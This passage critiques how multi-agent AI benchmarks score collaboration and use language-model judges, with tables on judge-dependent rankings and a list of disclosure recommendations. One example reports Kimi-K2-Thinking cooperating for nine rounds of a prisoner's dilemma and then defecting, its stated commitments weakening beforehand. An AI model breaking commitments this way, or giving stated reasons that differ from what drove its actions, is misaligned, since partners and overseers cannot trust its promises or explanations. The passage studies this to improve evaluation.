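Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 0.320. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success. That conclusion is misleading because nearly half of its tasks failed, and a failed task scores 0 however sensible the actions were. On the tasks Gemini's teams completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

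Counting only completed tasks also moves Claude Haiku 4.5 from second place to first, with 65%. The average over all tasks is the success rate multiplied by the average on completed tasks. Claude's teams wasted fewer actions when they succeeded, but Gemini's succeeded more often.

Gemini's overall lead also depended on which tasks the teams attempted. On 100 task variants with different goals, starting places or supplies, its average fell to 0.113, behind Claude and GPT-5 Mini.

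The measure also doesn't show how the agents divided the work. If two agents take ten actions each, the score is 0.5 whether five of each agent's actions contribute or all of one agent's and none of the other's do. Shu and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the share of each agent's own actions that contributed. An evaluator needs both measures to claim that a team worked together.

M3-Bench uses code to score agents' actions and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score their reasons and label each message as, for example, a promise, a threat or a concession. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

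| Rounds | Actions | Prosocial motive | Self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

The action score barely changed before the last round, but self-interest in the stated reasons nearly doubled and commitments in the messages weakened. These changes were possible warnings that a cooperation rate would not have shown. A result fails this last check if the record shows that it came about in a way the claim rules out. This result fails if the claim was that Kimi would cooperate even with no future rounds at stake.

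Xie and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such warnings come before a betrayal or how often they are false alarms. Their prompt also told each agent to maximise its own total payoff and to explain why its action did so given the remaining rounds, so some of the self-interest in Kimi's reasons may have been a response to that request. Stated reasons may also differ from what produced a decision. Xie and colleagues accept this and say they measure only the stated reasoning, which can still be useful when it conflicts with the action.

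They also compare how close each player's three scores are, and conclude that people are markedly more consistent than models. The published scores give this mixed support. In a simplified poker game, people's three scores lie within 4 points of each other and those of Claude Opus 4.5 within 7, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude's lie within 3 points and people's within 7. Similar scores also don't prove that a player did what it said. To check that, an evaluator has to compare each promise with the action that followed.

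### When the judge is a language model

One objection to both benchmarks is that a judge model adds its own scoring rule. AgentWorld prompts its judge to be inclusive and to mark any action that is even somewhat helpful. A stricter prompt would lower the scores even if the agents played the same way. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure an upper bound.

One way to address doubts about a judge is to ask it small factual questions. AgentWorld's judge, for example, decides whether catching a fish made it possible to hand the fish over later, rather than rating the quality of the teamwork. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with the main judge, GPT-4.1, on 69 of them (82%). Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with GPT-4.1 on 84% of 7,298 decisions. The four models that Shu and colleagues compared also ranked in the same order under three different judges.

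That last result is less reassuring than it seems because code, not the judge, decides which tasks fail and score zero, and success rates differ a lot between the models. Dividing each model's published average by its success rate gives the approximate share of contributing actions on completed tasks alone.

| Agents' model | Tasks completed | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Llama-4 Maverick |
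|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 65% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 63% | 52% | 74% |

On completed tasks, each judge ranks a different model first, so the ranking that is supposed to add information about collaboration depends on the judge. The ranking over all tasks stays the same when the judge changes, mainly because of the success rates. DeepSeek's figures come from only 20 tasks, but Claude's drop from 65% to 54% is measured over 45. Claude's lead on completed tasks is therefore a result of using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

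M3-Bench's judging is more subjective, since it covers qualities such as how persuasive a message is. Xie and colleagues report that the judge model's scores agreed strongly with those of three expert raters on 200 episodes, and that a second judge model reproduced their main findings. They run the judge five times on each item and require it to quote the text that supports each rating of the agent's reasons. Repeated runs reduce random variation but can't remove a bias that all five share. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also rated its own games and received the highest average score for messages. Xie and colleagues found no significant favouritism towards any company's models, but using a judge from outside the tested group would have removed this concern.

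Code applies the same rule every time, so it is a better choice than a judge for anything a program can check, such as payoffs or whether a player kept a simple promise. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because somebody still has to choose what the code counts, as the auction shows. For anything a program can't check, an evaluator should use at least two judges and draw conclusions only where they agree.

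### What a benchmark report should disclose

Other researchers can repeat most of these checks if the benchmark's authors publish enough of the record. They need:

- the payoffs, the rule for ending a game, and the full prompts, including anything the agents knew about how they would be scored;
- every player's move and payoff in every round, with the partner, the role and the random seed;
- the outcomes for background players, buyers and anyone else whom the main score leaves out;
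- failed games and unreadable replies, with an explanation of how the score treats them;
- the values that count as 0 and 1 on any common scale, and what each player gets without an agreement;
- the judge's exact version, its prompt and its individual labels;
- the changes of partner and wording that the authors tried, and those they considered important but didn't test.

Ye and colleagues' software logs each prisoner's dilemma decision in its own row, with the full prompt, the model's raw reply, both players' actions and payoffs, and whether the software could read the reply. Anyone with that log can exclude the unreadable replies from the cooperation rate, but they can't undo the effect on later rounds of a reply wrongly counted as a defection.

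Authors who can't release whole transcripts should at least publish both players' payoffs for each pairing. In the example with three simple programs, a reader who sees only the totals of 30, 64 and 39 can't work out who gained at whose expense. The three match scores (0–50, 30–30 and 9–14) are enough to calculate the first three rows of that table. If the reader also has the score between two copies of tit-for-tat, which is also 30–30, they can calculate the totals for any number of copies.
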